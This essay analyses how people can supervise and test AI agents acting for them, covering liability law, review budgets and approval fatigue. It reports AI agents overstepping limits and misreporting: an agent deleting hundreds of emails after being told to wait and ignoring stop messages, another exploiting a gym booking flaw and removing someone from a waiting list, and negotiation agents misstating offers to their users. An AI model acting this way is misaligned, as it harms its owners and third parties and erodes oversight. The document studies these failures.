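Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, adds that two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. The traveller therefore can't escape the booking just by saying that software made it. But neither law specifies how he and the company running his agent should divide the loss.

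In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice that its chatbot had given a passenger about fares. Desai and Riedl mention the case as a real example of software making an offer its owner didn't intend. The ruling helps customers who rely on a company's chatbot, but it may work against someone whose own agent makes a mistake. In his dispute with the hotel, the traveller is in the airline's position, because he deployed the software.

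The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and in some cases courts can presume the defect or its role in causing the harm. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a traveller who overpaid for a hotel would have to rely on other law, such as contract or consumer protection.

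Kolt warns that applying agency law naively could reward companies for exercising less control over their agents, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has. He suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. That would be the company running the agent in the case of the commission, but it might be the traveller if a purchase followed the traveller's own careless instruction.

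Proving what caused a bad booking would still be difficult. An outsider couldn't tell whether the agent chose the Grand because of the commission, because it guessed wrong about the traveller's taste, or because it tends to accept the first offer. The system prompt and commission records would help, but the company holds both. Cheong and colleagues therefore suggest shifting the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence. The company would then have to show that the commission did not influence the choice.

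Even with that advantage, few people would sue over a $35 loss, and most would never discover it. A company that earned an extra $26 on each of a million bookings would make $26 million. Requiring companies to disclose commissions, or banning commissions, would probably protect the traveller better than a right to sue, provided a regulator could inspect the agents' instructions and records.

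## Supervising hundreds of decisions a week

A ban on commissions would remove one cause of bad bookings, but the agent would still make ordinary mistakes. The owner can catch some of them by checking its work, but his time is limited, so he has to choose which decisions to check.

### A budget for review

Take again the agent that makes 300 decisions a week, ten with $400 at stake and the rest with $5. Suppose it now gets 3 per cent of them wrong instead of 5, but a proper check takes two minutes instead of one because the owner has to open the booking and compare it with his calendar. Nine decisions go wrong in an average week, and without any checks the expected loss is

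0.03 × (290 × $5 + 10 × $400) = $163.50

If his time is worth $30 an hour, each check costs him $1:

| What he checks | Time | Cost of his time | Loss that remains | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $163.50 | $163.50 |
| The ten large decisions | 20 minutes | $10 | $43.50 | $53.50 |
| All 300 decisions | 10 hours | $300 | $0 | $300 |

Checking everything is now worse than checking nothing, because each check takes longer and finds fewer mistakes. A check saves an average of $12 on a large decision and 15 cents on a small one. At this error rate, he should check a decision only if a mistake would cost more than about $33.

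The calculation assumes that mistakes are equally common among large and small decisions and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that he knows which decisions are large and catches every mistake in the decisions he checks.

Losses can vary widely when mistakes cluster. Nine mistakes cost $45 if they all fall on small decisions and $3,600 if they all fall on large ones. Suppose instead that the agent misreads every date in 3 per cent of weeks, getting all 300 decisions wrong, and makes no mistakes in other weeks. The average loss is still $163.50 a week, but the owner loses $5,450 in one week about every 33 weeks. One check on Monday morning would reveal the problem before most of the damage. Real mistakes are probably partly clustered, since a misunderstanding about hotels affects every hotel booking but no lunches. The owner should therefore check several kinds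 of decision.

He can also misjudge the stakes. A two-line email that looks like a $5 decision might accept a contract. If five of the 290 supposedly small decisions have $400 at stake, the loss that remains after he checks the ten obviously large ones rises from $43.50 to $102.75. Letting the agent sort the decisions may not help, because an agent that misunderstands an email may also misjudge its importance.

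### Approval habits

The weakest assumption is that the owner catches every mistake he looks at. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this idea to AI and asks how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The best evidence on fatigue comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands.

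Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a user who carefully read every request from an agent with a 3 per cent error rate would also approve 97 per cent. Anthropic was also promoting a mode in which software reviews most commands instead of the user.

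A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to a blog post by Hyrax, Anthropic's human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the automatic classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

An equally inattentive owner would gain little from checking his ten large decisions. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, $10 of his time would prevent $16.32 of losses, and at 5 per cent it would prevent only $6. He may catch more errors than this, because he can probably judge a flight more easily than a programmer can judge an obscure command, but approving each decision still doesn't guarantee that he'll notice a bad one.

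Habits also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

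Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust does, but they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Fewer comments are also weak evidence of inattention, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to explain than one who rejects it. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though this may only mean that they had more reviews waiting.

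Experienced users may also supervise differently rather than less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That approach works for a programmer who is watching the screen, but someone who delegates his dinner bookings is usually doing something else while the agent works.

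Some people give blanket permission just to stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" for this reason, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do.

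Developers should be careful what they infer from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than preference. An agent that learned its owner's preferences from his approvals would learn partly from requests he had approved without reading.

### The failures that users meet

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or building agents. The study looked for delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way its user didn't expect. Failing to solve a problem doesn't count by itself, but falsely claiming to have solved it does.

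The researchers built a first list of failures from 120 posts, then used a language model to look for missing types and to classify the whole collection. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human judgements, its labels were usually right but it missed about a third of the failures. The resulting taxonomy, called MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Typical failure | Share of reported failures |
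|---|---|---:|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Acts outside the task or without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flatters the user or sounds too confident | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
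| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

These shares show what people post about, not how often each failure happens. To estimate that, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios of five failures and said whether they had encountered them. The survey ranked failures in an order unrelated to their Reddit shares. Of the 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence, 15 had encountered one. Thirteen of 16 had encountered excessive flattery, 13 of 17 unjustified confidence, and 11 of 17 pointless running. Only five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose private information.

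These numbers are small, but people can report only the failures they noticed. Participants rated the most severe kinds of failure, including bypassed security controls and actions the agent should have asked about first, as the hardest to notice. The small number of reports is therefore only limited reassurance that such failures are rare.

Memory is also a poor record of failures. Before reading the scenarios, participants had to describe a failure from their own experience, and only about half gave a specific one. Nobody mentioned flattery, although most of those later asked about it recognised it. An owner who looks back over the past month and concludes that his agent has done well may have forgotten its failures.

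People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than people who only imagined it did, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. But the study recruited frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad experience.

Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy, at 36 per cent of those proposed. Changing permissions was more popular among people who had only imagined a failure than among those who had experienced one. New instructions are quick to write, but they work only if the agent still has them when it acts.

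### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her personal AI agent, the open-source program OpenClaw, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails.

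Yue gave a plausible explanation. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Her inbox filled the window, so the program condensed the earlier text to make room. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait, but the agent still had its task.

She told it twice from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end the program. Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into its permanent memory file, where condensing wouldn't have removed it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident because the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

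This is the clustering problem in practice, since one missing sentence led to hundreds of mistaken decisions within minutes. Her approval rule also existed only as text in the conversation. If the agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, losing the rule would have done no harm.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes revoking an agent's authority from shutting it down. Yue tried to revoke her agent's authority by sending a message, but only shutting it down worked, which she could do because it was running on her own computer. When an agent runs on a company's servers, the owner may be able to revoke its authority but not shut it down, because the company holds that power.

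### What changes when the user takes part

An owner who can't check everything might ask the agent to keep him informed. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user takes part in a negotiation. It covers seven games, such as selling a used bicycle, and eight models, with 11,200 runs in total.

In one condition, each agent received a full description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other, one of the agents had to learn those preferences by talking to its user, played by another language model. The user could give guidance at the start and answer questions during the negotiation, and had to approve the final deal, but did not see the agent's messages to the other side.

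Agents that could consult a user secured payouts 13.7 per cent higher on average than agents that could not. They held their positions longer and made smaller concessions. Consulting the user only at the start produced about half the gain, 7.0 per cent. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". If real negotiations work similarly, a few minutes of guidance at the start may be a good use of an owner's time.

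But the agents also misled their users in 14.3 per cent of games, mostly by misreporting what had happened. One agent urged its user to accept a price, saying the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. Another told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

Some of this is unavoidable in the design, since an agent with nobody to report to can't misreport. The agents' conduct towards the other side allows a fairer comparison. Misbehaviour of that kind, such as false statements about the offers so far, rose from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent of games when a user took part. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the difference. Agents also presented flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17 per cent of games, up from 3 per cent. None of the misbehaviour was associated with better payouts.

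Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its games, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6 per cent. A language model did the judging, and real users may ask harder questions than the simulated ones. Still, an agent's summary may describe things that didn't happen, so an owner needs to see the actual offers before he approves a deal.

### Comparing the instruments

An owner can control an agent in several ways besides approving its actions. Each way lowers one agency cost and raises another:

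| Instrument | What falls | What rises |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before acting | Residual loss, if he reads the request | Monitoring costs on every decision |
| Sampling afterwards | Monitoring costs, compared with approving everything | Residual loss from mistakes he finds too late |
| Spending caps | Residual loss from overspending | Residual loss from good purchases above the cap |
| Reversible steps | Residual loss, if he notices in time | Monitoring costs, such as dearer fares with free cancellation |
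| Narrow permissions | Residual loss from actions he never wanted | Monitoring costs of setting limits, and residual loss from useful tasks left undone |
| Activity logs | Monitoring costs of finding out what happened | Bonding costs, if the provider keeps the logs |

Approval works best when the agent asks for it rarely and the owner can understand what he is approving. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Plans and prompts aren't equally likely to need changes, but people probably also read a plan for a whole trip more carefully than the tenth request to open a website.

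**Sampling** catches few mistakes but can reveal that the agent has got worse. Suppose the owner checks 15 of the 290 small decisions each week, which takes half an hour and costs $15. At a 3 per cent error rate, he finds at least one mistake in 37 per cent of weeks. If an update raises the rate to 20 per cent, he finds at least one in 96 per cent of weeks, and usually several. The extra mistakes would cost him $246.50 a week. A year of sampling costs $780, so it pays for itself if it reveals one such change four weeks sooner than he would otherwise have noticed.

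**Spending caps** take almost no time, but they limit only money. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian who asked OpenClaw, running a Claude model, to book him a place in a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software, used it to book classes months earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another person from a waiting list. A spending cap would not have prevented this, and the person who lost a place had not chosen to delegate the booking.

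A cap on each purchase also fails if the agent makes many purchases below it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines the more general problem of permitted actions that together produce a forbidden result. It proposes an approval screen that links each request to what the agent has already done. For spending, a simpler solution is to add a weekly cap.

**Reversible steps** give the owner more time to check, but he still has to do the checking. If free cancellation adds $4 to each of the ten large purchases, he pays $40 a week and still spends $10 of his time looking for mistakes. Approving the purchases beforehand costs only the $10. Paying for cancellation therefore makes sense mainly when he is busy and the price might rise before he can answer. Other reversible steps cost almost nothing, such as archiving emails instead of deleting them. Tomašev and colleagues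 likewise recommend stricter control over sending an email than over drafting one.

**Narrow permissions** are most reliable when something other than the language model enforces them. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The owner also has to decide how narrow the permissions should be. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a tool called ConLeash let people set limits such as sending email only to addresses at one company. They granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as people with ordinary prompts did. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a rule that allows email only to colleagues can block messages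 the owner wants to send to someone who has changed jobs.

**Activity logs** don't prevent bad decisions by themselves, but owners need them to check a sample of decisions and to claim refunds. The booking service or email account should produce the log, because an agent that misreports its actions to its owner could also misreport them in a log it wrote itself. A list of every click would be almost as tedious to read as the approval prompts. Mittal and colleagues recommend organising the record around the user's goals and including evidence such as screenshots.

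### Penalties and guarantees

An employer can control many decisions by checking only a few if the employee fears the penalty. Suppose a travel assistant could add $20 to each expense claim, and her employer would notice only if he audited it. If he audits one claim in 20 and fines her $500 for a false one, each false claim gains her $20 but costs her an average of $25 in fines. She therefore has reason to file every claim honestly, including those he doesn't audit.

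A fine doesn't deter an AI agent, so checking 5 per cent of its decisions at random removes only about 5 per cent of the loss. For the agent with 300 decisions, the checks cost $15 and save $8.18. They are worthwhile only if someone uses the findings to prevent later errors. An owner who discovers that the agent has been booking hotels for the wrong date can correct the cause and improve every later hotel booking. A developer who corrects the same fault in the model can improve bookings for millions of people.

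The developer does respond to money, so a guarantee could restore some of the missing incentive. Suppose the developer refunds the whole loss whenever the agent gets one of the ten large decisions wrong. At a 3 per cent error rate, refunds average $120 a week per customer. If the developer can cut the error rate to 1 per cent by spending $20 a week per customer on automatic checks, refunds fall to $40 and it saves $60 a week after paying for the checks. Without the guarantee, the developer would still pay the $20, but its customers would get the benefit.

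The provider would need to charge at least $60 a week to cover the refunds and checks. An owner who can catch every mistake himself for $10 should decline the guarantee. An owner who catches only 13.6 per cent of them should accept, because relying on his own checks would cost him $113.68, including his time and the mistakes he misses. A guarantee is therefore worth most for mistakes that owners are bad at catching, provided they notice the damage later and can claim a refund without a lawsuit.

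Guarantees have agency problems of their own. An owner with full cover has less reason to write careful instructions, so a provider might refund only 80 per cent of a loss. The owner also won't spend ten minutes claiming $5 for a disappointing lunch, so for small amounts the provider would have to find the mistakes itself and pay automatically. It could do this for a wrong date or a broken spending cap, since both would appear in the log. It couldn't do it for a hotel that matched the booking but wasn't to the owner's taste, because only he knows whether he disliked it and a refund would give him a reason to say he did.

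## Testing an agent before trusting it with more

Only an agent's owner knows whether a hotel suited him, so only he can find out whether the agent would choose as he would. But people may decide what to delegate mainly by how much they trust the agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI agent to do. Trust in the agent best predicted their answers. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more delegation, also on a five-point scale.

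An owner may trust an agent more or less than the facts about it justify. Summer Yue trusted her agent with her real inbox because it had worked for weeks on a small one, but that gave her little reason to trust it. Someone who still checks every order of printer paper after 500 correct ones has good reason to trust the agent but doesn't. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed people about imagined agents, so their results can't show whether the respondents who trusted those agents were right to.

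### Deciding separately

An owner can get better grounds by making the same decisions as the agent without seeing what it chose. For weekday lunches, the test could work like this:

1. Before the first lunch, he decides what counts as a match and how many lunches to test. Requiring the same dish may be too strict if he would be just as happy with another.
2. The agent picks a lunch. Software saves the choice where he can't see it, along with the date and the version of the model.
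3. He picks from the same menu, and the software saves his choice before showing him the agent's.
4. The software adds the result to a record for weekday lunches, which it keeps apart from the records for dinners, flights and replies to friends.
5. He looks at each mismatch and notes what the agent's choice would have cost him.

He eats the lunch he picked himself, so the agent's mistakes do no harm during the test.

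Approvals can't replace the second and third steps. Anthropic reports a high approval rate for permission prompts, but that rate measures how rarely users objected, not how often they would have made the same choice. The traveller might well have approved the Grand in Lisbon, although he would have picked the guesthouse if he had searched himself.

*Choose Your Agent* gives some idea of how much it matters whether the person or the agent chooses first. Participants played a chip-trading game in groups of three, with an AI that helped in a different way in each game. As an adviser, it suggested a move before the player decided. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they submitted it unchanged 71 per cent of the time. When they wrote their own offer first, only 31 per cent changed it after hearing from the coach. The comparison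 is loose, because the coach's comments on many drafts may have been favourable and players had only 60 seconds a turn. Still, players usually kept whichever offer came first, so the owner should choose before he sees the agent's choice.

The test can also miss mistakes in the list of options. If the agent draws up a shortlist of hotels and the owner chooses from it, their choices may match even though the search missed a guesthouse the owner would have preferred. For some of the test cases, the owner should do the search himself.

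A mismatch isn't always the agent's mistake. People contradict themselves, so even an excellent agent will sometimes choose differently from its owner. The agent may also have information he lacks, such as the going rate for a room. In the chip game, accepted offers that players had made with the adviser's help created about 20 per cent more joint gain than those they had made alone, so a player who scored the adviser by how often it matched him would have given it a lower score for improving on his choices. This is why the owner needs the fifth step. To avoid defending his own choice, he could have the software show him both options a day later without showing who chose which.

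### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes mistakes at a constant rate e, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of getting through n cases without a mismatch is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The basic rule for asking allows an error rate e of 20 per cent for a $5 lunch. An agent with that error rate has a 5.5 per cent chance of ordering 13 lunches without an error, and a 4.4 per cent chance of ordering 14. An agent with an error rate of 20 per cent or more would therefore order 14 lunches without an error less than one time in 20. In statistical terms, after 14 such lunches the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is below 20 per cent.

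For longer records, the bound is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples of more than 30, so the lunch figure needs the exact formula. If a question costs the owner $1, the records he needs are:

| Cost of a mistake | Error rate allowed | Clean cases needed | Time at ten cases a week |
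|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 | 20% | 14 | 10 days |
| $40 | 2.5% | 119 | 12 weeks |
| $400 | 0.25% | 1,197 | 2.3 years |

Ten flights a week is far more than most people take. Someone who books two $400 flights a month would need about 50 years.

The owner could accept less certainty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that researchers running small early trials may want a confidence level other than 95 per cent. At 80 per cent, he would need 8 clean lunches or 643 clean flights, and the flights would still take more than a year at ten a week.

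Requiring a clean record also fails many good agents. One that gets 5 per cent of lunches wrong is well within the limit, but it has only a 49 per cent chance of matching 14 in a row. The owner can get equally strong evidence by allowing at most one mismatch in 22 lunches, or at most two in 30. This agent would pass those tests 70 per cent and 81 per cent of the time, respectively. He has to choose the rule before he starts, because even a poor agent will eventually match 14 in a row if he keeps testing.

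### When a record stops counting

These calculations assume that future decisions will resemble the ones in the record. They might not, for example if the record contains mostly easy decisions. In the lottery experiment, the agent that saw people's past choices did far better on the easy decisions than overall. An owner who tests his agent on lunches he eats alone learns little about how well it would choose a restaurant for a difficult client.

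*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. After 60 lunches without a mismatch, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5 per cent. But if only six of those lunches were with clients, the bound for client lunches is 39 per cent. He should therefore keep a separate record for client lunches, even if the software does not distinguish them from other lunches.

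Mistakes that come in clusters also weaken the evidence. An agent might misread every date in some weeks and none in others. If it books ten flights a week, 1,200 flights without a mistake cover only 120 weeks. The upper bound on the share of bad weeks is then about 2.5 per cent, ten times the limit for a $400 flight.

Preferences change while the record grows. A traveller who has had a child since his first hundred flights shouldn't count those flights as evidence about what he wants now. But if he counts only the past year, at ten flights a week he has 520, and even if the agent made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate is still about 0.6 per cent. The record that reflects his current preferences may never be long enough to justify trusting the agent with the most expensive decisions.

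When the developer replaces the model, the earlier matches between the agent's choices and the user's are evidence only about the old model. But the software has saved the user's own choices and the options he chose from, so it can give the new model the same cases and count the matches within minutes. The new model must not have his past answers to those cases in its memory, or it could copy them. Even if it does well on the old cases, it may still make new mistakes elsewhere, so he should also test it on some current decisions before restoring its authority.

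### Widening authority in stages

The decisions an owner can justify delegating soonest are also the ones that save him the most time. If the agent asked about all 290 small decisions a week, its questions would cost him $290. If it decided them alone and got 5 per cent wrong, the mistakes would cost him $72.50, so he would save $217.50 a week. Questions about the ten large decisions cost him $10 a week. Even a perfect agent could save him only that much, so he loses little by letting it ask about those decisions for years.

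He still needs evidence for each kind of small decision. If the 290 fall evenly into 20 kinds, each comes up 14 or 15 times a week, and a good week could supply all the records he needs. But some kinds will be rare, and collecting enough records for one that comes up once a month would take more than a year.

For lunches, he might widen the agent's authority in three stages. At first it only records its choices. Once it has passed the test, it orders lunches up to $20, and he has ten minutes to cancel each one. If that goes well, it orders without telling him, and he makes his own separate choice for one lunch in ten to keep the record up to date. He could go back a stage if the agent fails to match his choice on at least four of the last ten test lunches. An agent with a 5 per cent error rate would almost never miss that many, while one whose error rate had risen to 50 per cent would do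 so 83 per cent of the time. Dinners with clients would start at the first stage, however well the lunches had gone.

*Choose Your Agent* suggests something like the second stage, a "veto window" in which the agent acts by itself unless the user stops it in time. The paper warns that a user who feels he has to inspect every action loses the benefit. It didn't test a veto window, so we don't know whether people would use one sensibly.

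An owner can make it practical to test an agent on some expensive decisions by reducing what a mistake would cost. If he can cancel a flight for $4 and would notice a mistake in time, he can accept an error rate of 25 per cent, and 11 cases without a mistake are enough. The developer could also use other customers' bookings to measure mistakes that don't depend on taste, such as entering the wrong date. With 100,000 customers each booking one flight a week, it would have 1,200 bookings to check within about two hours. The owner's own record would then have to cover only his tastes, such as whether he hates layovers, which the developer can't learn from other customers. Mistakes about taste rarely waste the whole fare. However, he would have to trust the developer's figures, and the developer has an interest in reporting good ones.

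Programmers already give their agents more authority as they gain experience, though without a test like this. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of times its own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that staff had some reason to intervene less, whereas the fall in interventions alone could have meant that they were paying less attention. Programmers can often run the code to see whether it works, but there is no such check when an agent handles a dinner invitation.

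### What satisfied customers miss

Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment shows what an owner might overlook when asked whether he is happy with his agent, though asking him would be much easier than a match-rate test.

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the answers went into each agent's instructions. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled in the company's chat program. They couldn't consult the employees, and nobody had to approve a deal.

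Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out, and employees learned which market it was after filling in a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

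Employees did better with the stronger model. They completed about two more deals each, and Anthropic estimates that for the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so a buyer with the weaker agent paid extra equal to about a fifth of the typical price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because the deals weren't random and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

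Employees rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anthropic also asked employees to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

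People may be able to tell the difference despite those rankings. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with a true preference for Opus anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent. Asking about fairness is also a crude test, since $12 and $14.45 may both be fair prices for a used book. But the survey gives no sign that the employees with weaker agents knew they were losing money, much as Ellis and Huang's subjects failed to pick the better of their two agents. A loss of $2.45 is hard to notice without knowing what another agent would have paid.

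A loss that nobody notices still counts as residual loss. Someone who made 100 such purchases a year would be $245 poorer, and he would have no reason to change agents, so nothing would correct the problem.

A match-rate test wouldn't reveal the price difference either. It can show that the agent picks the bike its owner would pick, but not how well the agent bargains. Anthropic found the difference only because it sold the same goods several times with different agents. An individual can't do that with his own bike, so he would have to rely on a developer or an independent tester to run the comparison.

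The agents' knowledge of their owners was uneven. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had happened on such an accurate model of his preferences, but the agent also needed to know what he already owned. In a match-rate test, the owner would presumably have chosen not to buy a snowboard, so the purchase would have counted as a mismatch despite the agent's good guess about his taste. The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking him, but the agents weren't allowed to ask.

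Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their opening prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect wasn't significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with Imas and colleagues, who found that results varied with the prompts people wrote. An owner who told his agent to bargain hard and was pleased with the price might therefore have credited his instructions with a result that came from the model.

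Employees were enthusiastic, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they were trading with colleagues using money the company had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Enthusiasm affects the price differences less than it affects the survey answers, because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets. These differences could be larger in a market with professional sellers.

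### What people are willing to hand over

People's willingness to delegate a decision doesn't match how quickly they could gather evidence about the agent's performance on it. Wheeler and colleagues had each person rate nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 for no AI involvement to 4 for leaving the whole task to the agent. Travel had the highest average rating, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Travel includes low-stakes decisions, such as which way to drive to work, but also the $400 flights, for which an agent takes longest to build a convincing record.

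People also disagree in ways that averages don't show. In 17 per cent of answers about personal finance, people wanted to hand over the whole task, and in 19 per cent they wanted to hand over none of it. People worried a lot about privacy in this area, but their worries didn't predict how much they wanted to delegate once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. People wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling.

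When people described in their own words how they wanted the agent to work, many wanted it both to help them and to act independently. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for keeping the final say, but their count supports this only weakly. Just 9 per cent of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or control, though others may have taken it for granted. The sample also leaned towards AI, since all the participants had used it and 62 per cent viewed it positively.

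Keeping the final say was more clearly popular in *Choose Your Agent*, where people had tried the alternatives. Of the 243 participants, 44 per cent said they would want the adviser in another game, 15 per cent the coach and 19 per cent the delegate, which made moves the player could not veto. The rest wanted no AI.

The paper treats wanting a veto as a costly mistake, because only access to the delegate seemed to raise groups' earnings. The evidence for that is weak. Groups without AI achieved 54 per cent of the largest possible gain, and access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points. This increase was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03), but not after the researchers corrected for testing three forms of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so other differences could have contributed. Wanting a veto was also reasonable given what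 players knew, because the instructions deliberately didn't tell them that the AI bargained better than people usually do. The paper suggests showing users the agent's track record, which would give them a reason to give up the veto.

People may also want different things from an adviser than from an agent that acts for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second recommended it because keeping commitments builds a reputation. The third also appealed to kindness but recommended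 staying home, because friendships last longer when nobody overextends themselves.

When choosing an adviser for such a dilemma, participants picked the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision 40 per cent of the time. They picked the one that shared both 31 per cent of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent. Some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" decision, because Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked what they would do. The result therefore may not mean that people like advisers who disagree with them.

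The preference faded when participants considered the advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job applicants. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about whom to let draft a message, and 38 per cent about whom to let act for them. The drafting tasks were different from the others, but the figures for consulting and acting come from the same six tasks, so the extra reluctance to let an adviser act came from its greater authority.

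In the other 62 per cent of choices, participants were willing to let an adviser act, but the tasks were hypothetical, so they risked nothing by saying so. They had seen only the adviser's answers to eight other questions. Even if all eight had matched what they would have decided, the upper bound on the adviser's error rate would have been 31 per cent, and none of the answers would have shown how it screens job applicants.
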